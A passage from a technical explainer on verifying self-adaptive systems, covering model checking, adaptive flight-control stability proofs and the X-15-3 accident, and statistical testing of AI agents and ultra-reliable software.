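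The designers had evidently thought about the first property, since each Enactor did compare the age of the plans. The problem arose from the delay between the comparison and the write. If an engineer had modelled the two as a single step, the model checker would have found no error and the outage would still have happened. The model had to allow a delay of any length between them, however unlikely a long one seemed. A basic model checker explores unlikely orders of events as thoroughly as likely ones, and a model with two Enactors and a handful of plans would probably have been small enough to explore completely, although the right property is much easier to pick after the outage than before it.

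### Open choices with known probabilities

Basic model checking gives a yes-or-no answer, but many adaptive systems fail occasionally whatever they do, so a verifier needs to know how likely failure is, even though the system's choices are not yet fixed. A Markov decision process models this situation with a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

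A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Once the policy is fixed, the model has one failure probability. If the policy is unknown, the failure probability lies between the lowest and highest values that any policy can produce.

Suppose a system runs for 100 cycles and can use either of two configurations in each. A cycle fails with probability 0.01 in configuration A and 0.001 in configuration B, whatever happened in earlier cycles. The probability of at least one failure is then

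- always B: 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5%
- always A: 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

The verifier needs to check the adaptation logic only if the requirement allows a chance of failure between 9.5% and 63%. If the requirement allows 70%, any logic will meet it, even a badly faulty one. If it allows only 5%, no logic can meet it, and the engineers have to improve configuration B.

If the verifier can show that the logic uses B in at least 90 of the 100 cycles, the worst case becomes 1 − 0.999<sup>90</sup> × 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 17%, which meets a limit of 20% but not one of 15%. To meet the 15% limit, the logic may use A at most six times, since six uses give 14.3% and seven give 15.1%. An ordinary model checker can therefore check the probability requirement by testing whether the logic ever chooses A a seventh time within the 100 cycles.

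There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to choose between A and B over 100 cycles, far too many to try. A tool for Markov decision processes avoids this by working backwards from the end. Let *W*(*k*, *a*) be the worst-case probability of failure with *k* cycles left, when the logic may still use A in *a* of them. With no cycles left it is zero. Otherwise

*W*(*k*, *a*) = max{0.01 + 0.99 *W*(*k* − 1, *a* − 1), 0.001 + 0.999 *W*(*k* − 1, *a*)},

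where only the second term applies once *a* reaches zero. The first term covers the use of A: the system fails now with probability 0.01, or survives with probability 0.99 and may fail later. The second does the same for B. With an allowance of ten uses of A, the tool needs only about 1,100 values of *W*.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the engineers based the figure of 0.001 on one failure in 1,000 trial cycles, the true rate could easily be 0.003, and the worst case would then be 31% instead of 17%. The calculation also assumes that switching between configurations never fails. Ten separate uses of A require 20 switches, and if each switch fails with probability 0.002, the worst case rises from 17% to about 21%. This is a good reason to write requirements for transitions as well as configurations.

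### A verified loop on a university campus

ActivFORMS is a method for building self-adaptive software around models that engineers have already verified. Weyns and Iftikhar tried it on DeltaIoT, a network of 15 battery-powered wireless sensors at KU Leuven in Belgium. The sensors control access to laboratories, detect whether rooms are occupied and measure temperature. They send their data to a central gateway, with the more distant ones relaying it through other sensors. A stronger signal loses fewer packets but drains the batteries sooner, and interference changes over time.

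The adaptation loop can adjust each sensor's transmission power and split its packets among relays. Its goals are to keep average packet loss over 12 hours at or below 10% and to use as little energy as possible. If it finds no acceptable option, it must use maximum power and send a copy of every packet along every available route.

Weyns and Iftikhar modelled the adaptation loop's monitoring, analysis, planning and execution steps as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. They replaced everything outside the loop with stubs, simple stand-ins that supplied sample readings and received the loop's commands. The model checker Uppaal then tested the loop against properties that any such loop should have. For example, the executor should eventually carry out every planned step, and the loop should never finish with an incorrect adaptation or reach a deadlock,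 where no further step is possible. Another check confirmed that the loop could reach its fallback mode. Uppaal explored between 731 and 3,158 states per property and took 1.55 seconds on average.

Programmers normally have to translate a verified model into code, which can introduce errors. ActivFORMS avoids this step by running the verified models directly on a virtual machine. The guarantee therefore depends on the virtual machine, which its developers tested extensively but did not prove correct.

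These checks concern the loop's own workings, so they cannot establish that packet loss will stay below 10%, which depends on future interference. The loop therefore repeats part of the verification while the network runs. In each cycle of nine and a half minutes, it updates its estimates of interference and traffic, predicts the packet loss and energy use of 216 possible configurations, and chooses the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting the limit on packet loss. In one cycle, it switched from a configuration with 11.3% packet loss to one with a predicted loss of 9.5% and slightly lower energy use.

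The predictions come from statistical model checking, which simulates a model many times and counts how often the event of interest occurs. A standard formula gives ln(2/*α*)/(2*ε*²) as the number of simulations needed to estimate a probability to within ±*ε* with confidence 1 − *α*. At 95% confidence, that is about 740 for an accuracy of ±5 percentage points and about 18,400 for ±1 point. Uppaal uses a more efficient method, but in the experiments its time to check one configuration for packet loss grew in much the same way, from 8 to 204 milliseconds.

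The researchers compared this approach with exhaustive probabilistic checking, which calculates the probabilities exactly, and with the common practice of running the network at full power all the time. In 12-hour runs on the real network, the results were:

| Approach | Time to adapt | Average packet loss | Average energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivFORMS with statistical checking | 37 seconds | 4.9% | 12.5 coulombs |
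| Exhaustive checking | 8 minutes (the limit) | 6.1% | 13.3 coulombs |
| Constant full power | none | 2.6% | 17.2 coulombs |

Exhaustive checking gave exact answers but got through only about eight of the 216 configurations before time ran out, so it did slightly worse than approximate checking, which covered all of them.

DeltaIoT is fairly good evidence that engineers can verify a small loop with few resources and that the verified loop works on real equipment. However, it is only one network, and a lost packet there harms nobody. Weyns and Iftikhar also exclude properties that involve rare events, which are important for safety. An estimate accurate to ±1 percentage point cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

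When several loops share a system, verifiers also need properties that specify when a component should abandon its plan. DeltaIoT has one loop, so it makes sense to require the executor to carry out every planned step eventually. The first Enactor at AWS would have met this requirement, because it kept retrying until its plan was in place, but that was how the old plan replaced the new one.

### Checking an agent's decisions

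The stubs for DeltaIoT could represent the outside world with a few sample readings, but nobody can do the same for a robot on a public street. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who work on verifying autonomous systems, therefore check what the machine decides instead of everything that might happen around it. They set out this approach in works including *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2020).

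The method requires a design in which a symbolic agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, makes the high-level decisions. Separate software must turn sensor data into the agent's beliefs, and conventional controllers must carry out its actions. An agent for the insulin pump might have a plan to reduce the dose whenever it believes that glucose is falling and that the sensor is reliable.

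The model checker runs the agent's program with every possible combination and order of incoming beliefs, without simulating the patient or the sensor. Ten yes-or-no beliefs from outside give 1,024 combinations at any moment, however varied the outside world is. The result is a claim such as "the pump never increases the dose while it believes that glucose is falling".

Checking what the agent does when it believes glucose is falling doesn't establish what the pump does when glucose really is falling, because the belief may be wrong. Engineers still have to test the sensor and the software that interprets its readings. But the method separates the question of whether the agent's beliefs are true from the question of whether it acts correctly on them, and the two call for different kinds of evidence. This also makes failures easier to investigate, because if the pump gives a wrong dose, an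 engineer can see whether the agent had a false belief or a bad plan. The agent can also have beliefs about itself, such as that its sensor has drifted, so the same method can check how it uses its self-awareness.

Allowing every combination of beliefs produces some false alarms, because it includes impossible cases such as glucose rising and falling at once. Engineers remove these alarms by adding assumptions about which beliefs can occur together, but any of these assumptions could prove false in practice. For example, a faulty sensor might well report that glucose is both rising and falling.

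### Too many states

Each part that engineers add to a model multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion. In DeltaIoT, a network of *m* sensors has 6<sup>*m*/5</sup> configurations, so 15 sensors give 216 and 25 give 7,776. Even statistical checking would have needed 26 minutes to go through the larger set at the original accuracy, and only eight minutes were available. Looser accuracy settings would have cut the time to six and a half minutes.

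Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out details that do not affect the property. A model of the AWS fault must include the age of each plan but can omit the addresses inside it. Engineers may mistakenly leave out a detail that does matter, such as the delay between the check and the write. For quantities that vary continuously, such as the rate of an insulin pump, counting states is often the wrong approach, and engineers prove that the controller is stable instead.

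### Models that do not match the system

A system can satisfy every property in its model and still fail because the model is wrong. In DeltaIoT, the guarantee covers only the paths that the stubs exercised. The model may also be right at first and become wrong when conditions change.

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which designers intend a system to work safely. In the paper's simplified example, an uncrewed ship sails among two types of crewed vessel. A model divides the ship's surroundings into situations, according to how many vessels of each type are nearby and how soon a collision could occur, and includes the probability of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. The ship updates these probabilities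 as it sails and rechecks its safety requirements. If it finds a violation, it marks the most dangerous situation as one to avoid and recalculates, repeating this until the requirements hold or it reaches a limit.

The method removed the violations in 14 of 20 test cases, while a fixed controller failed in all 20. However, the requirements allowed up to a 95% probability of a near-catastrophic encounter within the next 50 situations, and up to a 99% probability of having too little time to react. A ship could therefore pass the check and still be very likely to come close to a collision. Keeping a real ship out of a situation that the model marks as forbidden also requires a manoeuvre that works, such as an emergency stop. The model describes the sea only in terms of other vessels and the time to a collision, so it cannot account for a sandbank even if its probabilities are updated.

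### Learned planners and language models

All these methods require a model of the adaptation logic. Such a model is difficult to write when the logic includes a component learned from data.

The mildest case is a learned filter added to a verified loop that has too many configurations to check. The filter predicts which configurations are promising, and the statistical model checker examines only those. The checker's results for these configurations are as good as before, but the filter may have discarded the best one. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, put the expected error of the combined result at √*r* + *κ*, where *r* is the filter's average squared error on new cases and *κ* is the checker's error.

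Nobody knows *r* in advance, but learning theory limits how far it can be from the average squared error on the training data. With probability at least 1 − *η*, the difference is no more than

*δ* = (*b* − *a*) √{[*d*(ln(2*m*/*d*) + 1) − ln(*η*/4)]/*m*},

where *m* is the number of training examples, *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest possible squared errors, and *d* measures how flexible the learning method is. For linear regression, *d* is the number of inputs plus one.

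The limit can be very loose. If a filter predicts packet loss from 15 inputs after training on 10,000 examples, and no prediction can be wrong by more than 20 percentage points, the formula gives *δ* ≈ 0.0046 at 95% confidence. Even if the filter fitted its training data perfectly, its typical error could be almost 7 percentage points without breaking the guarantee, in a network where packet loss is allowed to reach only 10%. The filter may do far better in practice, but it is not guaranteed to. Gheibi and colleagues also assume that the training examples and the new cases come from the same distribution. This assumption is awkward for self-adaptive systems, which engineers build to deal with changing conditions.

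Linear regression is one of the simplest learning methods. If a language model plans the adaptations instead, its rules are spread across billions of learned numbers, its input can be any text, and its answer may depend on how busy the server is. Engineers cannot reduce this to a list of states and transitions small enough to explore. If the planner can also rewrite its own rules, verification is subject to general limits on what anyone can prove about arbitrary programs.

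A verifier can still assume that the planner might propose anything. In the example with 100 cycles, if a language model picks the configuration, the failure probability could be anywhere between 9.5% and 63%. If the engineers add a small program that counts the uses of A and blocks an eleventh, the worst case falls to 17% again. They can then model-check that program instead of the planner. This works only if every change has to pass through the program and somebody can list the possible actions and their risks in advance. These conditions are straightforward to meet for a pump that chooses between two schedules, but much harder for an AI agent that can write and run its own code.

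## Proving that a self-tuning controller is stable

An aircraft's pitch and roll vary continuously, so engineers try to prove that its controller is *stable*, which in this section means that its errors stay within some limit.

The same movement of an aircraft's control surface has a much larger effect in dense air than in thin air. Most flight controllers handle this with gain scheduling, in which engineers work out suitable settings for many speeds and altitudes beforehand and the controller looks them up. An adaptive controller works out its own settings during the flight. Engineers have flown such controllers since the 1960s, so aviation has been trying to verify machines that change themselves for longer than most fields.

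### A proof in one dimension

In model-reference adaptive control, engineers specify how the aircraft should respond, and the controller adjusts itself until the aircraft responds that way. Let *x* be the roll rate, *r* the pilot's command and *u* the controller's output. In the simplest case the aircraft obeys

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*,

where *x*′ is the rate of change of *x* and *a* is a constant that nobody knows. If *a* is positive, the aircraft is unstable without a controller. The engineers choose a reference model

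*x*<sub>m</sub>′ = −*a*<sub>m</sub>*x*<sub>m</sub> + *r*,

with *a*<sub>m</sub> positive. The controller applies *u* = −*θx* + *r*, where *θ* is the gain that it tunes. The ideal gain is *θ*\* = *a* + *a*<sub>m</sub>, which would make the aircraft behave exactly like the model, but the controller cannot calculate it without knowing *a*. It therefore uses the error *e* = *x* − *x*<sub>m</sub> and changes its gain at the rate

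*θ*′ = *γxe*,

where *γ* sets the speed of adaptation. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives

*e*′ = −*a*<sub>m</sub>*e* − (*θ* − *θ*\*)*x*.

The proof uses a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The idea is to find a quantity that measures how far the whole system is from its ideal state, and then to show that this quantity never increases. A suitable choice here is

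*V* = *e*²/2 + (*θ* − *θ*\*)²/(2*γ*).

Its rate of change is

*V*′ = *ee*′ + (*θ* − *θ*\*)*θ*′/*γ*
= −*a*<sub>m</sub>*e*² − (*θ* − *θ*\*)*xe* + (*θ* − *θ*\*)*xe*
= −*a*<sub>m</sub>*e*².

This update rule is chosen because it makes the terms that contain the unknown *θ*\* cancel. Since *V* never increases, its starting value limits both the error and the gain. For example, if *a* = 1 and *a*<sub>m</sub> = 2, then *θ*\* = 3. If the controller starts with *θ* = 0, no error and *γ* = 10, then *V* starts at 0.45, so the error can never exceed √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and *θ* stays between 0 and 6. A further step shows that the error shrinks to zero as long as the command stays within some limit.

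This result is strong because it covers every command and every value of *a*, but it holds only while the update rule itself stays fixed.

### Where the proof stops

The proof does not establish that *θ* reaches its ideal value. Suppose the pilot gives no command and a gust sets *x* to 0.1. With the same numbers as before, *x* grows to about 0.33 before the controller brings it back to zero, and *θ* stops at about 2.05. The aircraft is now stable, but it will recover from the next gust only about half as fast as the engineers specified. The controller stopped adjusting *θ* because the error had fallen to zero. For *θ* to converge to its ideal value, the command has to keep exercising the aircraft, a condition engineers call persistent excitation.

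A more serious problem is that the equation for the aircraft ignores the time that real control surfaces take to move and the small errors in sensor readings. Suppose the controller's output passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each before it affects the aircraft. A standard calculation shows that the aircraft is then stable only if *θ* is between 1 and 16.2. Suppose also that the sensor always reads 0.1 too high.

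If the pilot gives no command, the reference model stays at zero and the update rule becomes *θ*′ = *γ* × (measured *x*)². This is never negative, so *θ* can only rise. As *θ* rises from its ideal value of 3, the measured error is about 0.1/(*θ* − 1), which falls from 0.05 to less than 0.01, so a tester who watched only the error would think the controller was improving. After a little over three hours, *θ* passes 16.2 and the aircraft begins to oscillate. The oscillation increases the measured error, which pushes *θ* up even faster.

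Faster adaptation lowers the guaranteed limit on the error but worsens the drift. Raising *γ* from 10 to 100 cuts the limit in the first example from 0.95 to 0.30, but the gain in the second example would then pass 16.2 in about 20 minutes.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

Researchers had proved several adaptive controllers stable by the end of the 1970s. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues pointed out that all these proofs unrealistically assumed that engineers know the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between the control and the response. The two extra lags in the example above raise it from one to three. Rohrs and colleagues argued that every physical system has such extra dynamics at high frequencies, and that trying to model them all is futile.

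They traced the danger to the update rule, which multiplies two signals and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, and the waves are roughly in step, the product is positive on average and the total keeps growing. They found two ways for this to happen:

- The pilot's command contains a wave at a frequency where the aircraft does not match the reference model, so the same wave appears in the error. If the extra lags delay the wave by half a cycle, the controller's corrections reinforce it.
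- A disturbance that nobody measures enters the aircraft's output. It can have any frequency, and even a constant offset will do, as in the example of the drifting gain.

They considered the second more worrying because it is hard to filter out. They called parts of their explanation heuristic and supported those parts with simulations.

The theorems were still correct, but their assumptions did not hold for real machines. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions of their paper. In 1983 they wrote that a physical system using these controllers "will eventually become unstable". In 1985 they said that instability was likely if engineers used the controllers exactly as published, and they acknowledged newer work suggesting that persistent excitation might overcome some of the problems. But they warned that the remaining tolerance for error could be extremely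 small. The commands that destabilised the controllers in the paper already counted as exciting by the usual measure, so a command also needs enough of its variation at low frequencies.

### Putting a ceiling on the gain

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) lists more than a dozen publications from 1979 to 1992 on making adaptive controllers robust to disturbances and missing dynamics. One remedy is to stop adapting when the measured error is small enough to be noise. Another is to let the gain leak slowly back towards a safe value. A third, called projection, keeps the gain within a range the engineers chose in advance. In the example, a ceiling of 10 would have kept *θ* below 16.2 however long the flight lasted.

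Proofs that these remedies work took longer. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) noted that most replies to Rohrs were qualitative or held only near a particular operating condition, and often needed persistent excitation. They proved that projection keeps a system with one main variable bounded under any command, for a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues reported a related result in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear systems whose states can all be measured by sensors.

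I think of these as good answers to Rohrs's mathematical point, but they leave work for the verifier.

The ceiling has to be high enough for every condition the aircraft will meet and low enough for the dynamics left out of the model, so the engineers still need to know something about those dynamics. In the example, a ceiling of 20 would have been useless. A bounded error can also be large, so an aircraft that shakes violently between fixed limits satisfies the theorem.

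### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. NASA and the US Air Force had three, and only the third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. The MH-96 raised its gain until it detected the start of an oscillation and then lowered it, which kept the gain as high as possible throughout the flight. No one had proved that the controller was stable, but pilots generally rated X-15-3 as good as or better than the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

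On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight as follows:

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Electrical arcing in a wing-tip experiment starts to disturb the aircraft's power supply |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
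| 1 min 33 s to 1 min 53 s | The aircraft banks too far in a planned manoeuvre and starts drifting to the right |
| 2 min 54 s | Ground control tells Adams that his heading is "real good" |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports that he is in a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
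| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

The adaptive controller did not start this sequence. Barshi and colleagues blame the arcing, which they attribute to the managers' failure to require environmental tests of the experiment before installing it. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the danger. They think he could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. Adams's control inputs suggest that he misread an instrument with two display modes.

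But Barshi and colleagues do attribute the aircraft's break-up to loads from the controller's oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he changed to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, but he apparently forgot under an extremely high workload. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. The design also allowed a controller failure to interfere with the pilot's own control.

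Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original investigation also suspected vertigo. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

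### Flying the accident again with a modern controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked whether a controller designed with a stability proof would have coped better. In the simulation, described in their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they modelled the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The MH-96's gain oscillated, as it had in the 1967 flight.

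They then replaced the MH-96 with a new design that combined a gain schedule for ten flight conditions with an adaptive part. The adaptive part allowed for the limits of the control surfaces and kept its own parameters below a ceiling. With the same fault, the new design completed the flight almost as well as with no fault, although the damaged surface had an effective range of only 6 degrees either way instead of 30.

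The 2008 paper concludes that with such a controller all the X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". The simulation doesn't support a claim that broad. The researchers had no flight-recorder data, so they had to assume what the fault was, based on the radio transcript. Their model did not reproduce the excessive banking or the recovery from the spin. It also replaced the pilot with an automatic controller that always steered towards the planned path, which ruled out the misreading of instruments. The supporting proof, in Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, also requires commands to change slowly enough. The simulation does show that the new design tolerates one kind of sudden damage much better than the MH-96.

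*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and emphasises how the electrical and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions. A stability proof for the controller would not have addressed those failures. NASA remained interested in adaptive control after the accident, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

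### A neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network that kept learning in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. The controller used a model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements would produce the desired response, and the network added corrections where the real aircraft differed from the model. Engineers limited the size of these corrections, and the pilot could switch back to a conventional controller.

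In one series of tests, software held one of the horizontal tail surfaces still to imitate a jam, and pilots flew in formation with and without the network. NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but that pilots tended to get into a rolling oscillation, in which their own corrections kept the aircraft rocking from side to side. A proof that covers only the controller and the aircraft can miss this kind of problem, because the pilot reacts to the controller while the controller adapts to the aircraft.

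### Certification in 2008 and the theory in 2026

In 2008, the NASA engineer Stephen Jacklin examined why no commercial aircraft used a controller that learned in flight. The main reason, which Tavčar and colleagues also cite, was that nobody had decided how to certify one. Jacklin's list of what was missing included a certification plan, tools for analysing whether a learning controller is stable and how fast it converges, and measures of its performance outside normal flight conditions. He also called for better simulation and for software that monitors the controller's health in flight.

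Cost was another obstacle. Tavčar and colleagues report estimates from a US Air Force study of intelligent and adaptive control, also published in 2008. At the time, design-stage testing took 27% of the total cost of developing a system, and verification and validation could rise to 67% for new flight controllers unless engineers found better methods. If the two figures cover the same work and other costs stay the same, that work would cost about five and a half times as much. Both figures are now 18 years old, and the second was a forecast.

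The theory has improved since then. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a wide class of nonlinear systems with random disturbances, and gives rates of convergence. It also allows for dynamics that the model leaves out. If *Y* stands for the recent outputs and *U* for the recent control inputs, the missing part may be as large as

*δ*(1 + ‖*Y*‖ + ‖*U*‖),

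where the double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. The guarantee holds as long as *δ* is no greater than a threshold *δ*<sub>0</sub>. This is more useful to a verifier than a proof that assumes a perfect model, because it turns the quality of the model into a number with a pass mark.

The result extends to neural networks. A larger network can fit the aircraft more closely, which reduces the error *δ*, but it may also respond more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers the threshold *δ*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose a small network has an error of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.04, and a larger one has an error of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.01. The larger network is more accurate, but both errors exceed their thresholds, so the result covers neither network. The paper leaves the relation between a network's design and its threshold to future research. Engineers also have to estimate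 *δ* from flights or simulations, and the largest error may occur in conditions they didn't test.

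## Testing when the same test can give different results

When a system's responses vary, each test run shows only one of the things it might have done. The tester is therefore drawing a conclusion from a sample, as an engineer does when estimating a controller's largest error from a few test flights. The conclusion can still be sound if the tester makes enough runs and the system stays the same throughout.

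### How many runs are enough

Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests for an online shop, and a tester watches it handle one correctly. An agent that got 95% of requests wrong would still have a 5% chance of passing this test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single pass therefore rules out only failure rates above 95%.

If each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

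*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000.

The tester should also work out how often a good agent would fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% fails a tenth as often as a 1% requirement allows, but it gets through 300 runs without a failure only 74% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim, but the same agent passes it 92% of the time.

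The tester has to choose the plan before starting. If the tester starts with the 300-run plan and switches to the 473-run plan after a failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 7.5% chance of being accepted, instead of 5%. Rerunning a failed test until it passes is the same mistake, but much worse. An agent that fails a task 20% of the time has a 99.2% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

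These figures assume that the agent is the same in every run. If it adapts every 50 runs and the earlier evidence does not carry over, only the latest 50 runs count, and the bound for the current version is 5.8%. Running more tests doesn't help, because run 300 is only the fiftieth run of the sixth version. A tester can instead save the agent's state just after it adapts and restore that state every 50 runs, so that six batches give 300 runs of one version, but in use the agent will adapt again after 50 requests and no longer be the version tested.

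People who rely on a system usually need it to work many times in a row. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 43% chance of succeeding in eight runs in a row, if the runs are independent. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed in 98.7% of runs.

An average over many tasks can hide how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first agent would succeed eight times in a row on only 43% of tasks, compared with 90% for the second. A tester can tell them apart only by repeating each task. The difference also matters for repairs, because a tester can reproduce the second agent's fault.

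### Measurements of AI agents

AI researchers write the chance of succeeding in all of *k* attempts as pass<sup>*k*</sup>. The measure comes from τ-bench, a test that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. Agents served simulated customers of a shop and an airline, following a written policy and using tools that changed a database. The test compared the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks, and in the shop its pass<sup>8</sup> was below 25%. Newer agents succeed far more often.

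Agents can be inconsistent even when nobody asks them to make random choices. In 2026 tests by Qi and colleagues, 2 of 188 function calls (about 1.1%) changed with the batch layout. With so few events, the true rate could be as high as 3.3%. Agents make many calls, and if each varied independently at 1.1%, an agent that made 50 calls per task would make at least one different call in 41% of tasks.

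A different call isn't necessarily wrong, because the agent may reach the same result another way. Text can also differ and still be correct. In the 2025 test at Thinking Machines Lab, the answers about Richard Feynman first differed in how they named his birthplace, and both versions were right. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states whether it compares wording, actions or final results.

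### Failure rates too low to measure

For the most critical systems, the 3/*n* rule requires more testing than anyone can do. Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this very low limit reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

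Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

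They then asked whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate the rate at each point in the mission.

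Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for a further time *t* after a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failure is

*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Anyone who is confident after that test that it will run for a million hours must have been nearly as confident before it, and needs to justify that belief in some other way.

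They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Both points apply even more to a self-adaptive system, because each adaptation is a change that no programmer has reviewed.

Driverless cars have a less extreme target, but testing is still impractical. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about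 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles are enough to test a claim about injury rates.

A larger fleet of 2,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in about seven and a half months. But the cars would have to use the same software throughout, and the public would be exposed to the risk during the test.

Regulators differ in the evidence they ask for. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead of statistical proof about software faults. The United Kingdom's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests. It can ask for statistical tests because each protection system in a nuclear plant is one of several layers and has a less demanding reliability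 target.

### When earlier runs still count

A system's past operation can support a useful claim about its near future even when it cannot establish a tiny failure rate. The strength of that claim depends largely on the chance that the system is much worse than its makers believe. For a workshop, Strigini (2025) gave the example of new airliner models, where 90% of models have an accident rate of at most one in 10 million flights and 10% have a rate of one in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of new model they are boarding faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad models. This risk falls quickly as the model flies safely, because a bad model would probably have had an accident already.

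Bishop and colleagues turn this reasoning into a calculation. In its simplest form, the assessor supplies one number, the probability that the system has no faults that could cause an accident. Suppose this is 90% and the system then operates for a period *T* without an accident. The assessor wants to know the risk of an accident over the next 5*T*.

The risk depends on how bad the system is if it does have faults, which nobody knows. Let *s* be the probability that a faulty system gets through one period safely. After one safe period, the risk over the next five is

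[0.1*s*/(0.9 + 0.1*s*)] × (1 − *s*<sup>5</sup>).

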